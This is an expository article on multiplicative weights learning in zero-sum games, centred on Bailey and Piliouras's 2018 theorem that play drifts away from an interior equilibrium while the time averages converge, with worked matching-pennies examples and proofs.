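# Multiplicative Weights in Zero-Sum Games: The 2018 Divergence Result of Bailey and Piliouras and the Learning Rules That Followed

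## Zero-sum games, multiplicative weights and the guarantee about averages

A zero-sum game is a contest between two players in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Two-player poker is an example if the house takes no cut. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such game with finitely many moves has a solution, in which each player chooses moves at random with probabilities that do as well as possible against an opponent who plays well. Anyone who knows the whole game can compute these probabilities with a linear program. The theory of learning in games studies another way to find them, in which two players who may know very little about the game play it repeatedly and shift probability towards moves that have done well.

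The best-known rule for this shifting is the multiplicative weights update (MWU). Its standard guarantee, which dates from the 1990s, is that if both players follow the rule, the averages of their strategies over all rounds come close to a solution. The guarantee covers only the averages, and in 2018 Bailey and Piliouras proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that when the game has a solution in which both players use all their moves, the strategies themselves drift away from it.

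### Games, strategies and equilibrium

Player 1 has m actions, player 2 has n, and an m × n payoff matrix A describes the game. When player 1 picks row i and player 2 picks column j, player 1 receives A(i, j) and player 2 loses the same amount. In matching pennies, each player shows one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ, so the matrix has +1 on the diagonal and −1 off it, as in Bailey and Piliouras's *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019).

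A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions: a list p = (p(1), …, p(m)) of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Showing heads three times in four is the mixed strategy (0.75, 0.25). The strategy is fully mixed if every action has positive probability. The edge of the strategy space consists of the strategy pairs in which at least one action has probability zero. If player 1 plays p and player 2 plays q, player 1 earns on average

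pᵀAq = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(i) A(i, j) q(j)

and player 2 earns −pᵀAq. (Some authors have player 1 minimise this quantity and player 2 maximise it. Only the signs change.)

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (p\*, q\*) from which neither player gains by changing alone:

pᵀAq\* ≤ p\*ᵀAq\* ≤ p\*ᵀAq for every p and every q.

The only equilibrium of matching pennies has both players showing heads half the time. If player 1 showed heads more than half the time, player 2 would do best to show tails every time, and player 1 would then want to show tails too. An equilibrium is interior if both its strategies are fully mixed, as they are here. By von Neumann's theorem, every zero-sum game has at least one equilibrium. All equilibria of a game give player 1 the same payoff, called the value of the game, which is 0 for matching pennies.

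### Two ways to measure how far off a pair of strategies is

The duality gap adds up what the two players could gain by best-responding to each other's current strategy. Player 1 could gain max pʹᵀAq − pᵀAq by switching to the best pʹ, and player 2 could gain pᵀAq − min pᵀAqʹ by switching to the best qʹ. The current payoff cancels in the sum:

DG(p, q) = max over pʹ of pʹᵀAq − min over qʹ of pᵀAqʹ.

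The gap is zero exactly at equilibrium. In matching pennies, if player 1 shows heads with probability x and player 2 with probability y, the gap is |2x − 1| + |2y − 1|. At x = 0.75 and y = 0.5 it equals 0.5, because player 2 could win half a unit per round by always showing tails, while player 1 could gain nothing against an opponent who shows heads half the time. A pair is an ε-approximate equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, so any pair with a gap of at most ε is one.

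The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to the current strategies, summed over players, or KL distance for short:

KL = Σᵢ p\*(i) ln(p\*(i)/p(i)) + Σⱼ q\*(j) ln(q\*(j)/q(j)).

The KL distance between the equilibrium and the current strategies is zero when they are equal, and it grows without limit as the current probability of an action used in the equilibrium approaches zero. If the equilibrium is interior, every point on the edge is therefore at infinite KL distance from it. The duality gap is bounded, and in matching pennies it never exceeds 2. At x = 0.999999, y = 0.5, the gap is about 1, while the KL distance is 6.2.

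A small KL distance forces a small gap. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) gives the inequality DG² ≤ 4M² · KL, which holds when no entry of A is larger than M in absolute value. A small gap does not force a small KL distance, because dividing every payoff in a game by 1,000 makes the gap 1,000 times smaller at every pair of strategies but leaves the KL distance unchanged. A learning rule can therefore reach a small gap while its KL distance stays large, so it matters which measure a theorem uses.

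### The multiplicative weights update

In round t the players hold mixed strategies pₜ and qₜ. Action i would have earned player 1 the amount (Aqₜ)(i) in that round. MWU multiplies the action's probability by the exponential of that payoff, scaled by a step size η > 0, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

pₜ₊₁(i) = pₜ(i) · exp(η (Aqₜ)(i)) / Σₖ pₜ(k) · exp(η (Aqₜ)(k)).

Player 2 does the same with payoffs of the opposite sign:

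qₜ₊₁(j) = qₜ(j) · exp(−η (Aᵀpₜ)(j)) / Σₖ qₜ(k) · exp(−η (Aᵀpₜ)(k)).

When both players update in this way, each in response to the other, they are in self-play. The next pair (pₜ₊₁, qₜ₊₁) is a fixed function of the present pair (pₜ, qₜ), so the starting point and η determine all later play. In matching pennies, for instance, each player's new probability of heads depends on both players' current probabilities, x and y.

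Each player must see what each of their own actions would have earned against the opponent's current strategy, but need not know the matrix or even how many actions the opponent has. Unrolling the formula shows that pₜ(i) is proportional to p₁(i) times the exponential of η times the total that action i would have earned so far, so the order in which the payoffs arrived makes no difference. Because the rule multiplies only by positive numbers, a player who starts fully mixed stays fully mixed, although some probabilities can get arbitrarily close to zero.

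Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, then at AT&T Labs, introduced the rule in this general form under the name Hedge. Their 1997 paper, *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, starts with a gambler who splits his stake among several friends and wants to do nearly as well as if he had backed the luckiest one throughout. Their version multiplies each friend's weight by β raised to the power of that friend's loss, with β between 0 and 1. Setting β = exp(−η) and counting losses as negative payoffs gives the formula above. They present Hedge as a generalisation of Littlestone and Warmuth's "weighted majority" method, which combines yes-or-no predictions from a panel of experts.

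Another ancestor of MWU is fictitious play, a procedure from 1950s economics in which each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. In their survey *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale also trace MWU to a randomised variant of fictitious play that Grigoriadis and Khachiyan published in 1995 as a way to solve zero-sum games. MWU softens fictitious play by giving more probability to actions with better records, instead of always choosing the action with the best record.

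Freund and Schapire applied multiplicative weights to repeated games in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (1996), and more fully in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). They objected to computing an equilibrium by linear programming and then playing it because the game matrix may be unknown or too large, and because the opponent may be weak, in which case another strategy could do better than the equilibrium strategy.

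### Why low regret makes the averages right

Regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best single action in hindsight. After T rounds, player 1's regret is

R₁ = maxᵢ Σₜ (Aqₜ)(i) − Σₜ pₜᵀAqₜ,

and player 2's, R₂, is the same with the signs reversed. Suppose player 2 shows heads in seven rounds out of ten while player 1 tosses a fair coin throughout. Always showing heads would have earned player 1 seven wins less three losses, or 4, and the fair coin earns 0 on average, so the regret is 4 in total and 0.4 per round. A no-regret rule drives the regret per round to zero whatever the opponent does.

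MWU achieves this if the player fits η to the length of play, with a step of order 1/√T for T rounds. No single fixed η is enough against every opponent. The proof is short and starts from a bound that holds for any one η. Let payoffs lie between −1 and 1, let η be at most 1, and let player 1 start from the uniform distribution. Give each action a weight of 1/m at the start and multiply it every round by the same exponential as in the rule, but leave out the rescaling. Let W be the total weight. Since eᶻ ≤ 1 + z + z² for z between −1 and 1, W grows in round t by a factor of at most 1 + η pₜᵀAqₜ + η², which is at most exp(η pₜᵀAqₜ + η²). After T rounds, then, ln W is at most η times player 1's total earnings plus η²T. On the other hand W is at least the weight of the best single action alone, so ln W is at least η times that action's total minus ln m. Putting the two together and dividing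 by ηT gives

R₁/T ≤ ln m/(ηT) + η.

Hong, Dedania and Gangam reach the same bound in the lecture notes *Online learning and a proof of minimax theorem* for a similar rule, which multiplies each weight by 1 + η times the payoff instead of by the exponential.

The step from regret to equilibrium is pure bookkeeping. Let p̄ and q̄ be the time averages, the plain means of all the strategies played so far. Add the two regrets. The payoffs that the players actually received appear once with each sign and cancel, which leaves

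R₁ + R₂ = maxᵢ Σₜ (Aqₜ)(i) − minⱼ Σₜ (Aᵀpₜ)(j) = T · [maxᵢ (Aq̄)(i) − minⱼ (Aᵀp̄)(j)] = T · DG(p̄, q̄).

The last step uses the fact that some single action is always among a player's best responses. So the duality gap of the averages equals the sum of the two players' regrets per round. This is an exact identity, which Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras (2022), in *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games*, also use, and it holds for any pair of learning rules. If both are no-regret rules, the averages must approach equilibrium. For MWU in self-play,

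DG(p̄, q̄) ≤ (ln m + ln n)/(ηT) + 2η.

A smaller η reduces the second term but increases the first, which measures how slowly the players move off their starting point. If both players have n actions and know in advance that they will play T rounds, they can set η = √(ln n/T), and the bound becomes 4√(ln n/T). In matching pennies with T = 10,000, the step is about 0.008 and the averages have a gap of at most 0.033. Getting the guarantee down to 0.01 takes about 111,000 rounds, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many.

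Freund and Schapire's theorem differs a little from this self-play version. They take losses between 0 and 1 and a learner with n actions, set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln n/T)), and show that against any sequence of opposing strategies the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most √(2 ln n/T) + ln n/T. They then have the learner play an opponent who best-responds in every round, and both players' average strategies come within that margin of optimal. Because the margin shrinks to zero as T grows, von Neumann's theorem follows.

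Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim, in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Algorithms for Zero-Sum Games*, state that when two MWU players face payoffs between −1 and 1, their averages form an approximate equilibrium with error at most 4.83 (√ln m + √ln n)/√T. No rule can achieve a better rate than 1/√T against an arbitrary opponent, but two cooperating copies of a rule can converge faster. Daskalakis and colleagues built a more elaborate rule whose averages in self-play approach equilibrium at a rate of about (ln T)/T, and showed that no rule working from similarly limited information can beat 1/T.

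If the players keep η fixed while T grows, the first term of the bound goes to zero but the second stays, so the bound guarantees only an error of order η. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, stresses this because summaries of the classical result often leave it out. He writes that the classical arguments do not make clear whether the averages converge at all under a fixed step. Players who do not know T can restart with a smaller step each time the number of rounds doubles, but then the step is no longer fixed.

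For matching pennies with η = 0.2, the bound levels off at 0.4, only slightly below the gap of 0.5 that the pair (0.75, 0.5) has before any learning. A more careful estimate halves the η term, so the bound levels off at 0.2 instead. By the tuning formula, 0.2 is the right step size for a match of about 17 rounds. The bound is an upper limit, and the actual error of the averages may be far smaller.

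### An average can settle while play does not

Even where the averages converge perfectly, the strategies may not. Suppose that in matching pennies the pair (x, y) runs through

(0.75, 0.5), (0.5, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5), (0.5, 0.75)

and then starts again. Each move makes sense as a reaction. Player 1 leans towards heads, so player 2 retreats from heads; player 1, who wants to match, follows; and so on round the loop. After every fourth round the averages are exactly (0.5, 0.5), and after T rounds their duality gap is at most 1/T, a better rate than MWU's guarantee offers. Yet the current pair has a gap of 0.5 in every single round, and a KL distance of 0.1438 in every single round. Someone who saw only the running averages could not tell these two players from a pair who had settled down to tossing fair coins.

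The last iterate is the strategy played in the current round. If the last iterates converge, so do the averages, but the loop shows that the averages can converge when the last iterates do not. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, call it "an unsatisfactory feature of known results" that no-regret learning reaches equilibrium only on average, and note that the last iterate commonly diverges or enters a cycle. The players in the loop above never play the equilibrium. An outsider could compute p̄ and q̄ from the record and use them, which may be enough for anyone who only wants to solve the game, but it would be false to say that the players themselves converge to equilibrium.

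### Matching pennies in log-odds

The loop was constructed by hand, but we can also run MWU itself on matching pennies, starting from x = 0.75 and y = 0.5 with step size η = 0.2. In the first round, player 2 plays heads and tails with equal probability, so both of player 1's actions earn 0 and x stays at 0.75. But against x = 0.75, heads earns player 2 −0.5 and tails earns +0.5. The rule therefore multiplies player 2's probabilities of heads and tails by exp(−0.1) and exp(0.1), and after rescaling, y falls from 0.5 to 0.450.

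A change of variables makes the arithmetic much lighter. Let a and b be half the log-odds of x and y:

a = ½ ln(x/(1 − x)), b = ½ ln(y/(1 − y)).

Fair coins correspond to a = b = 0, the edge lies at infinity, and solving for the probabilities gives 2x − 1 = tanh a and 2y − 1 = tanh b. Heads earns player 1 the amount 2y − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2y. One round of MWU therefore multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by exp(2η(2y − 1)), the rescaling factor cancelling out of the ratio. Taking half the logarithm, and repeating the calculation for player 2 with the opposite sign, turns the whole rule into

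aʹ = a + η tanh b, bʹ = b − η tanh a,

where the primes mark the next round's values. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, neither number ever moves by more than η in a round.

The KL distance to equilibrium simplifies too. Player 1's share is ½ ln(0.5/x) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − x)), which equals −½ ln(4x(1 − x)). Because 4x(1 − x) = 1 − tanh² a = 1/cosh² a, that share is just ln cosh a, and the total is

KL = ln cosh a + ln cosh b.

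Wibisono and colleagues use the same ln cosh function when they simulate two-action games. At the start a = ½ ln 3 = 0.5493 and b = 0, so the KL distance is ln(2/√3) = 0.1438. The duality gap in these variables is |tanh a| + |tanh b|, which is 0.5 at the start, as before. The first few rounds are as follows.

| Round | a | b | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5493 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.5493 | −0.1000 | 0.750 | 0.450 |
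| 2 | 0.5294 | −0.2000 | 0.742 | 0.401 |
| 3 | 0.4899 | −0.2970 | 0.727 | 0.356 |

Player 2 moves away from heads, and player 1 begins to follow, in the same direction of travel as the hand-made loop.

The short form also turns the theorem about averages into something exact for this game. Each round adds η(2y − 1) to a. Over T rounds the change in a is therefore 2ηT(ȳ − ½), where ȳ is player 2's average probability of heads, and the change in b is −2ηT(x̄ − ½). Hence

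DG of the averages = (|a_T − a₀| + |b_T − b₀|)/(ηT),

where a₀ and b₀ are the starting values and a_T and b_T the values after T rounds. If play ever returned exactly to its starting point, the averages over that stretch would be exactly (0.5, 0.5), however wide the excursion in between. Play need not return, or even stay bounded, for the averages to come right in the long run: it is enough that a and b grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

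## Multiplicative weights against itself: the 2018 divergence theorem

In the running example of matching pennies, the KL distance to equilibrium rises from 0.1438 to 0.1488, 0.1539 and 0.1590 over the first three rounds, and it keeps rising for as long as the two players keep playing. Bailey and Piliouras presented the general form of this result at the 2018 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation.

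### The theorem

If a zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium and both players use MWU, starting fully mixed but not at equilibrium, then the KL distance to the equilibrium never falls, and play moves to the boundary of the strategy space. For any small δ, there is a round after which some action always has probability below δ, though not necessarily the same action each time. Older analyses of MWU bounded the round-to-round rise in KL distance from above to get a regret bound, while Bailey and Piliouras bounded it from below and found a bound that is never negative.

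Many games have no interior equilibrium. Take matching pennies and give player 1 a third action, "forfeit", which loses 1 whatever player 2 does. In equilibrium player 1 plays heads and tails with equal probability and never forfeits, so the equilibrium lies on the boundary of the strategy space. For such games Bailey and Piliouras proved that play approaches the smallest product of sub-simplexes that contains all equilibria. A sub-simplex is the set of strategies that use only certain actions. In this example, the product pairs player 1's mixtures of heads and tails with all of player 2's strategies. The equilibrium is interior to that smaller space, so by the first part of the theorem, play that starts there away from equilibrium diverges from it.

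The probability of playing forfeit quickly becomes negligible. In each round, MWU multiplies the probabilities of heads and tails by exp(ηz) and exp(−ηz) for some z, multiplies that of forfeit by exp(−η), and then rescales all three. The ratio of the forfeit probability to the geometric mean of the other two therefore shrinks by a factor of exp(−η) per round. With η = 0.2, it shrinks by a factor of about 500 million over a hundred rounds. The game then reduces to ordinary matching pennies, in which play spirals outward.

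If the only equilibrium is a pair of pure strategies, the smallest product is that point, so approaching it means converging to equilibrium. The divergence therefore concerns games in which at least one player must play a mixed strategy.

For general games, the proof that actions unused in equilibrium lose their probability relies on the theorem about averages. Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, give a version modelled on the 2018 proof, for games with a unique equilibrium on the boundary and small enough steps. Against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, some unused action earns less than the value of the game by some d > 0. The opponent's average strategy ends up within order η of equilibrium, so if η is small, that action falls behind the used ones by at least d/3 per round on average. MWU turns a difference in total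 payoff into a ratio of probabilities, so after T rounds the odds of the unused action against a used one are at most of order exp(−ηdT/3). The players' actual strategies on the used actions move away from equilibrium, even though their averages end up close to it.

### Why the KL distance rises

Cheung independently proved the interior case in the same year, using a short proof with explicit constants. The version below is for two players with a common step size.

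Only the current probabilities change from one round to the next, so the change in the KL distance is

KLₜ₊₁ − KLₜ = −Σᵢ p\*(i) ln(pₜ₊₁(i)/pₜ(i)) − Σⱼ q\*(j) ln(qₜ₊₁(j)/qₜ(j)).

By the MWU formula, ln(pₜ₊₁(i)/pₜ(i)) equals η(Aqₜ)(i) − ln Z₁, where Z₁ = Σₖ pₜ(k) exp(η(Aqₜ)(k)) is the factor that player 1 divides by when rescaling. Player 2 has a similar factor Z₂ = Σₖ qₜ(k) exp(−η(Aᵀpₜ)(k)). Substituting both gives

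KLₜ₊₁ − KLₜ = ln Z₁ + ln Z₂ + η(pₜᵀAq\* − p\*ᵀAqₜ).

The two terms in the bracket cancel because the equilibrium is interior. If player 2 plays q\*, every action that p\* uses must earn player 1 the same amount, since otherwise player 1 could gain by dropping the worse ones. An interior p\* uses every action, so any strategy earns player 1 exactly the value of the game against q\*. Similarly, if player 1 plays p\*, player 1 earns the value whatever player 2 plays. Both terms in the bracket therefore equal the value.

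In a game without an interior equilibrium, the bracket can be negative. In the forfeit game, it equals minus the current probability of forfeiting, which gives an inward pull that weakens as that probability approaches zero.

The rest of the expression is ln Z₁ + ln Z₂. Player 1 earns pₜᵀAqₜ and player 2 earns the negative of that, so subtracting η times each player's own payoff changes nothing in the sum:

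KLₜ₊₁ − KLₜ = [ln Z₁ − η pₜᵀAqₜ] + [ln Z₂ + η pₜᵀAqₜ].

Each bracket is now the logarithm of an average of exponentials minus the average of the exponents. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this difference is at least zero, and it is zero only if all of the player's actions earn the same payoff. For small η the bracket is close to ½η² times the variance of the payoffs across the player's actions, weighted by their current probabilities. So the KL distance rises fastest when payoffs vary most across the players' actions, and the rise per round is of second order in the step size.

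Cheung proves lower and upper bounds to go with this estimate. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and η at most 1/4, let V be the variance of exp(η × payoff) − 1, summed over the two players. The KL distance then rises by between V/4 and V in one round. The proof adds a quadratic term to the logarithm. Over the range that y = exp(η × payoff) − 1 can take, ln(1 + y) + y²/4 is concave and ln(1 + y) + y² is convex. Jensen's inequality gives the lower bound from the first function and the upper bound from the second.

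The running example can be used to check these bounds. In the first round only player 2's payoffs vary, between −0.5 and +0.5 with equal probability. With η = 0.2 the two values of y are −0.0952 and 0.1052, and their variance is 0.0100, so the rise should lie between 0.0025 and 0.0100. It is 0.0050, which matches ½η² times the payoff variance of 0.25.

### Why play must reach the edge

A distance that always rises might still level off. The last step of the proof rules this out. Suppose that the KL distance stayed below some number K for ever. Play would then remain in the region where the distance lies between its starting value and K. This region is closed and keeps clear of the edge, where the distance is infinite. It keeps clear of the equilibrium too, because there the distance is zero. (If the game has several interior equilibria, the KL distance to each of them never falls, so play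 cannot close in on any of them.)

At every point that play could visit in that region, at least one player has actions that earn different amounts, because if all actions earned the same for both players, neither could gain by switching and the pair would be an equilibrium. The one-round rise is therefore positive at every such point. It is also continuous in the strategies, and a continuous positive function on a closed and bounded set has a positive minimum r. The distance therefore rises by at least r per round and passes K after at most (K − KL₀)/r rounds, where KL₀ is its starting value. This contradicts the supposition, and since K was arbitrary, the KL distance grows without limit.

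Once the distance exceeds K, some action must have low probability. The distance is at most the sum of p\*(i) ln(1/p(i)) over all actions of both players, so at least one of the m + n terms is K/(m + n) or more, and the corresponding probability is at most exp(−K/(m + n)). As Cheung notes, play therefore makes only finitely many visits to any region bounded away from the edge.

This argument does not depend on the step size η. A smaller η only makes the rise smaller. With η = 0.01, the first round of the running example would add 0.0000125 instead of 0.0050, and the players would still end up at the edge.

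### The geometry of the drift

In half log-odds coordinates, one round of MWU moves the point (a, b) by η(tanh b, −tanh a). The KL distance, ln cosh a + ln cosh b, rises most steeply in the direction (tanh a, tanh b). The two directions are perpendicular, so each step runs along the tangent to a contour of equal KL distance. These contours are closed convex curves around the origin, so a straight step along the tangent always lands outside the contour, where the KL distance is larger.

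Lazarsfeld and colleagues describe this picture for games of any size. They define an energy by taking the logarithm of the summed exponentials of each player's accumulated payoffs, then adding the results across players. If the game has an interior equilibrium, the change in this energy exactly equals the change in the KL distance. Because the energy is convex and each MWU step is perpendicular to its gradient, the energy cannot decrease. If the steps were infinitely small, the energy would stay constant and play would circle, as a later section describes.

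The spiral widens as the example continues. The point takes 36 rounds to circle the equilibrium once, completing about a quarter turn every nine rounds.

| Round | x | y | KL distance | Gap of current strategies | Gap of averages so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.1438 | 0.500 | – |
| 9 | 0.478 | 0.218 | 0.1922 | 0.608 | 0.684 |
| 18 | 0.187 | 0.537 | 0.2523 | 0.700 | 0.378 |
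| 27 | 0.535 | 0.845 | 0.3244 | 0.760 | 0.245 |
| 36 | 0.873 | 0.491 | 0.4080 | 0.764 | 0.060 |

After one full turn around the equilibrium, which takes 36 rounds, player 1 plays heads with probability 0.873, up from 0.75, and the KL distance from the equilibrium has nearly tripled. Over the same rounds, the players' average strategies have come close to 50/50.

Play can be plotted in the square with coordinates 2x − 1 and 2y − 1, whose sides are the edge of the strategy space. To leading order in η, the second-order rises over one turn sum to η times the area that the loop encloses. The first loop encloses an area of about 1.3, which at η = 0.2 predicts a rise of 0.26, and the actual rise is 0.264. The whole square has area 4, so no turn at this η can add much more than 0.8.

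Each turn also takes longer than the last, because a and b move by at most η per round and have further to go. Far from the origin, the contours look like diamonds on which |a| + |b| equals a constant E. A full turn there takes about 4E/η rounds and adds about 4η to E, so E grows by about η²/E per round and is roughly η√(2T) after T rounds. At T = 10,000 this gives E ≈ 28 and a KL distance of about 27. By the exact formula for averages in this game, the duality gap of the averages is about 28/(0.2 × 10,000) = 0.014. The general bound for a step size of 0.2 gives only 0.2, even in its sharper form. In matching pennies, the averages therefore converge to the exact equilibrium under a fixed step even though the strategies drift to the edge, because E grows like √T and the gap is about E/(ηT).

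Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved a result of this kind for gradient descent, which adds payoffs to a strategy and projects back onto the simplex instead of multiplying. For every two-action game with a unique interior equilibrium and every fixed step, regret grows in proportion to √T, so the averages converge to the exact equilibrium. The proof has the same structure as the estimate above. The energy rises by a roughly constant amount in each stretch of play, and the length of a stretch is proportional to the energy, so T rounds contain on the order of √T stretches. They conclude that an unstable equilibrium need not prevent low regret, and that the instability can even help to prove it.

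### How far the result extends

The 2018 paper lists several ways to change the setting without getting rid of the divergence.

The two players may use different step sizes, but the proof then needs a small repair because payoffs multiplied by different η no longer cancel. Cheung divides each player's share of the KL distance by that player's step size before adding the shares, and this weighted sum never falls.

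The theorem also holds for more than two players if each interacting pair plays a zero-sum game and every player uses a single mixed strategy against all neighbours. In Cheung's proof, the unwanted terms cancel separately for each pair. They are four sums of the two players' payoffs, two added and two subtracted, and the four sums are equal when the payoffs always add up to the same constant. Cheung calls networks of such games graphical constant-sum games. Bailey and Piliouras also cover affine variants of these networks and a linearised MWU, whose multiplier is a linear approximation to the exponential.

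The players may also use other follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) rules, and not necessarily the same one, so MWU may face gradient descent. As Cheung summarises the paper, rules that always keep strategies fully mixed, as MWU does, converge to the edge. For rules that can put an action's probability at exactly zero, Bailey and Piliouras proved only that play comes arbitrarily close to the edge infinitely often, so it might still return to the interior. A proof that drives the distance to infinity cannot work for gradient descent, because its natural distance, half the squared Euclidean distance, is finite everywhere on the edge. The 2019 paper ruled out endless returns to the interior for gradient descent in two-action games by proving that, from any start other than equilibrium, there is a round after which at least one player always plays a pure strategy.

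Finally, the paper allows step sizes to decrease over time, though Cheung describes the allowed decrease as mild. Matching pennies shows why the decrease must be limited. Because the second derivative of ln cosh is at most 1, one round multiplies the KL distance by at most 1 + η². If η in round t is 0.2/√t, the product of these factors over T rounds grows only about as fast as T to the power 0.04, and after a million rounds the KL distance has less than doubled. If the steps shrink like 1/t, the product stays bounded, so the players may never get near the edge.

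### Does anyone use a fixed step?

That calculation bears on the main complaint about this line of work. Cheung's version, which covers only constant steps, appeared at NeurIPS in 2018, and the referees' reports are public. One referee asked why anybody would run multiplicative weights with a constant step, since a player who wants vanishing regret without knowing the length of the match needs a decreasing one. Another called constant steps "not the most common setup in practical applications". The first referee also doubted that the result was surprising, because work by Sorin and by Benaïm had already shown that constant-step versions of a continuous process can behave very differently from the process itself.

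The complaint has merit for players who tune the step to the length of the match. In matching pennies the textbook choice is η = √(ln 2/T), and over T rounds the KL distance grows by a factor of at most (1 + ln 2/T)ᵀ, which is less than 2. Two players who start at (0.75, 0.5) and play 10,000 rounds with the matching step of 0.0083 finish with a KL distance between 0.1438 and 0.288. They stay far from the edge but don't get closer to equilibrium. The theorem therefore still rules out convergence of their strategies, though "divergence" is a strong word for this.

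Cheung defends the fixed step on the grounds that a diminishing step would be unnatural in models of population dynamics and evolution. He also used the divergence to derive a lower bound on regret. For any action, the logarithm of the ratio between its current and starting probabilities is at most η times the amount by which that action has out-earned the player. Play eventually leaves the neighbourhood of its starting point for good. In every round after that, at least one player has an action whose probability has risen by a definite margin, so that player's total regret is at least a constant divided by η. If a player with n actions starts from the uniform distribution, the constant is at least 1/(4(n − 1)). Regret per round therefore cannot shrink faster than 1/T when both players run MWU with a fixed step. In the running example, the bound is far below the actual regret. It is about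 0.8 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, whereas the two players' regrets add up to about 140 after 10,000 rounds.

Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, showed that once play is close to the edge, it is chaotic and keeps returning to near-pure strategies that are not equilibria.

### What "converges" should mean

Textbooks and papers often say that MWU, or no-regret learning in general, converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Bailey and Piliouras meant their theorem to challenge this claim. In their 2019 paper, they describe the players' actual behaviour as "antithetical to convergence to equilibrium" and put "converge" in quotation marks when they recount the classical result.

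Part of the disagreement comes from using "convergence" in different senses. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026), which studies a different family of rules, adds a third sense to convergence of the averages and of the last iterate. This is best-iterate convergence, in which the smallest duality gap in any round so far goes to zero. Even if the gap in the current round goes to zero, the strategies need not settle on one equilibrium when the game has several, since they could keep moving among them.

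For MWU with a fixed step and a unique interior equilibrium, the 2018 theorem rules out last-iterate convergence, and a short further argument also rules out best-iterate convergence. The KL distance from the equilibrium never drops below its starting value, and the duality gap has a positive minimum over all strategy pairs at least that far away, including those on the boundary. In the running example this minimum is 0.5, which is also the starting gap, so the players never reach a smaller gap than the one they begin with.

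The theorem about averages still holds because its proof depends only on the regrets, not on where the strategies go. In the match in the table above, the average strategies approach equilibrium while the strategies themselves move away from it.

How much the loss matters depends on what the equilibrium is used for. Game theorists often use it to predict how people, firms or animals will behave, and Bailey and Piliouras think the result is serious for that purpose. Zero-sum games are the most favourable setting for the equilibrium concept, and MWU is a standard model of players who respond sensibly to what has paid off. If equilibrium does predict behaviour even there, they argue, real players must depart from this kind of learning and follow rules tailored to seek equilibrium. Bailey and colleagues describe an equilibrium player as defensive, limiting losses by being unpredictable. They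 describe learners in the sampled version of MWU as "strong-headed", playing with full confidence whatever has good returns at the moment, although an opponent could exploit it. Player 1 is similarly exposed at round 36 in the version without sampling. Someone who always showed tails against player 1's strategy from that round would win about 0.75 per round, while the averages so far would suggest a near-fair game.

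This argument seems right about MWU but is weaker as a general claim about behaviour. The theorem covers players who keep a fixed step size forever and see the payoff of every action in every round, and it is an open question how many real players resemble them. The tuned players of the previous section stay roughly where they began for the whole match. Their behaviour doesn't support equilibrium as a prediction, but they don't move to pure strategies either.

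The averages are still enough to solve a game, and keeping them requires only one running total per action. Requiring the strategies themselves to converge can even slow learning. In a setting where players see only the rewards of the actions they take, *The Harder Path* (2026) proves that no pair of rules run independently by the two players can guarantee a last-iterate error that shrinks faster than T to the power −1/4, whereas the averages can reach a rate of 1/√T.

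Researchers have nonetheless gradually turned to last iterates over the past decade, according to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026). The paper calls last-iterate convergence highly desirable for applications. The average strategy does not help players who must perform well while they are still learning, because their payoff in each round comes from their current strategies.

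## What play does near the edge: near-extinction, return and chaos

The divergence theorem implies that some action's probability is always tiny once a match has gone on long enough. One action could die out for good, or different actions could nearly die out in turn, as they do in matching pennies.

### Long stays and quick changes

In the running example with η = 0.2, the half log-odds a and b at about round 10,000 move around a diamond on which |a| + |b| is about 28. When a = 0 and b = 28, player 1 is just switching from tails to heads, while player 2 shows heads almost every time. Soon both players are showing heads and player 1 wins every round. Player 2 keeps showing heads because MWU works from total payoffs, and in player 2's totals heads leads tails by 280. Each lost round cuts that lead by only 2, so player 2 needs about 140 rounds to give up heads. By then player 1 has built up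 a similar lead for heads, and will lose to tails for the next 140 or so rounds.

Player 2 takes only 23 rounds to go from 99% heads to 1% heads, so both players put at least 99% probability on one action for about 117 of the 140 rounds. At the end of the stay, player 1's probability of tails is about 5 × 10⁻²⁵.

Nearly all the growth in KL distance happens at the changeovers, and it makes each stay about a round longer than the one before. After T rounds there have been roughly √(2T) stays, and the current one lasts roughly √(2T) rounds, which is about 1,400 when T is a million. This estimate doesn't depend on the step size η, but the length of a changeover does, at about 4.6/η rounds. Near-pure stays begin within a few hundred rounds when η = 0.2, but only after something like 100,000 when η = 0.01, where a changeover takes 460 rounds.

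Play cycles in the sense that it always visits the corners in the same order: both heads, heads against tails, both tails, tails against heads. A strict cycle would also return to its starting point after a fixed time, but here each lap takes about 16 rounds longer than the last, and play never returns to an earlier position.

### Why no action dies out

Cheung proved that something similar happens in every zero-sum game whose only equilibrium is interior, if the step is small enough. The theorem depends on a number θ, the smallest loss in value that removing any one action of either player would cause its owner. θ is positive in these games, because a player who could give up an action without losing value would have an equilibrium strategy that never used it. In matching pennies, a player left with only one side of the coin loses every round, so θ = 1.

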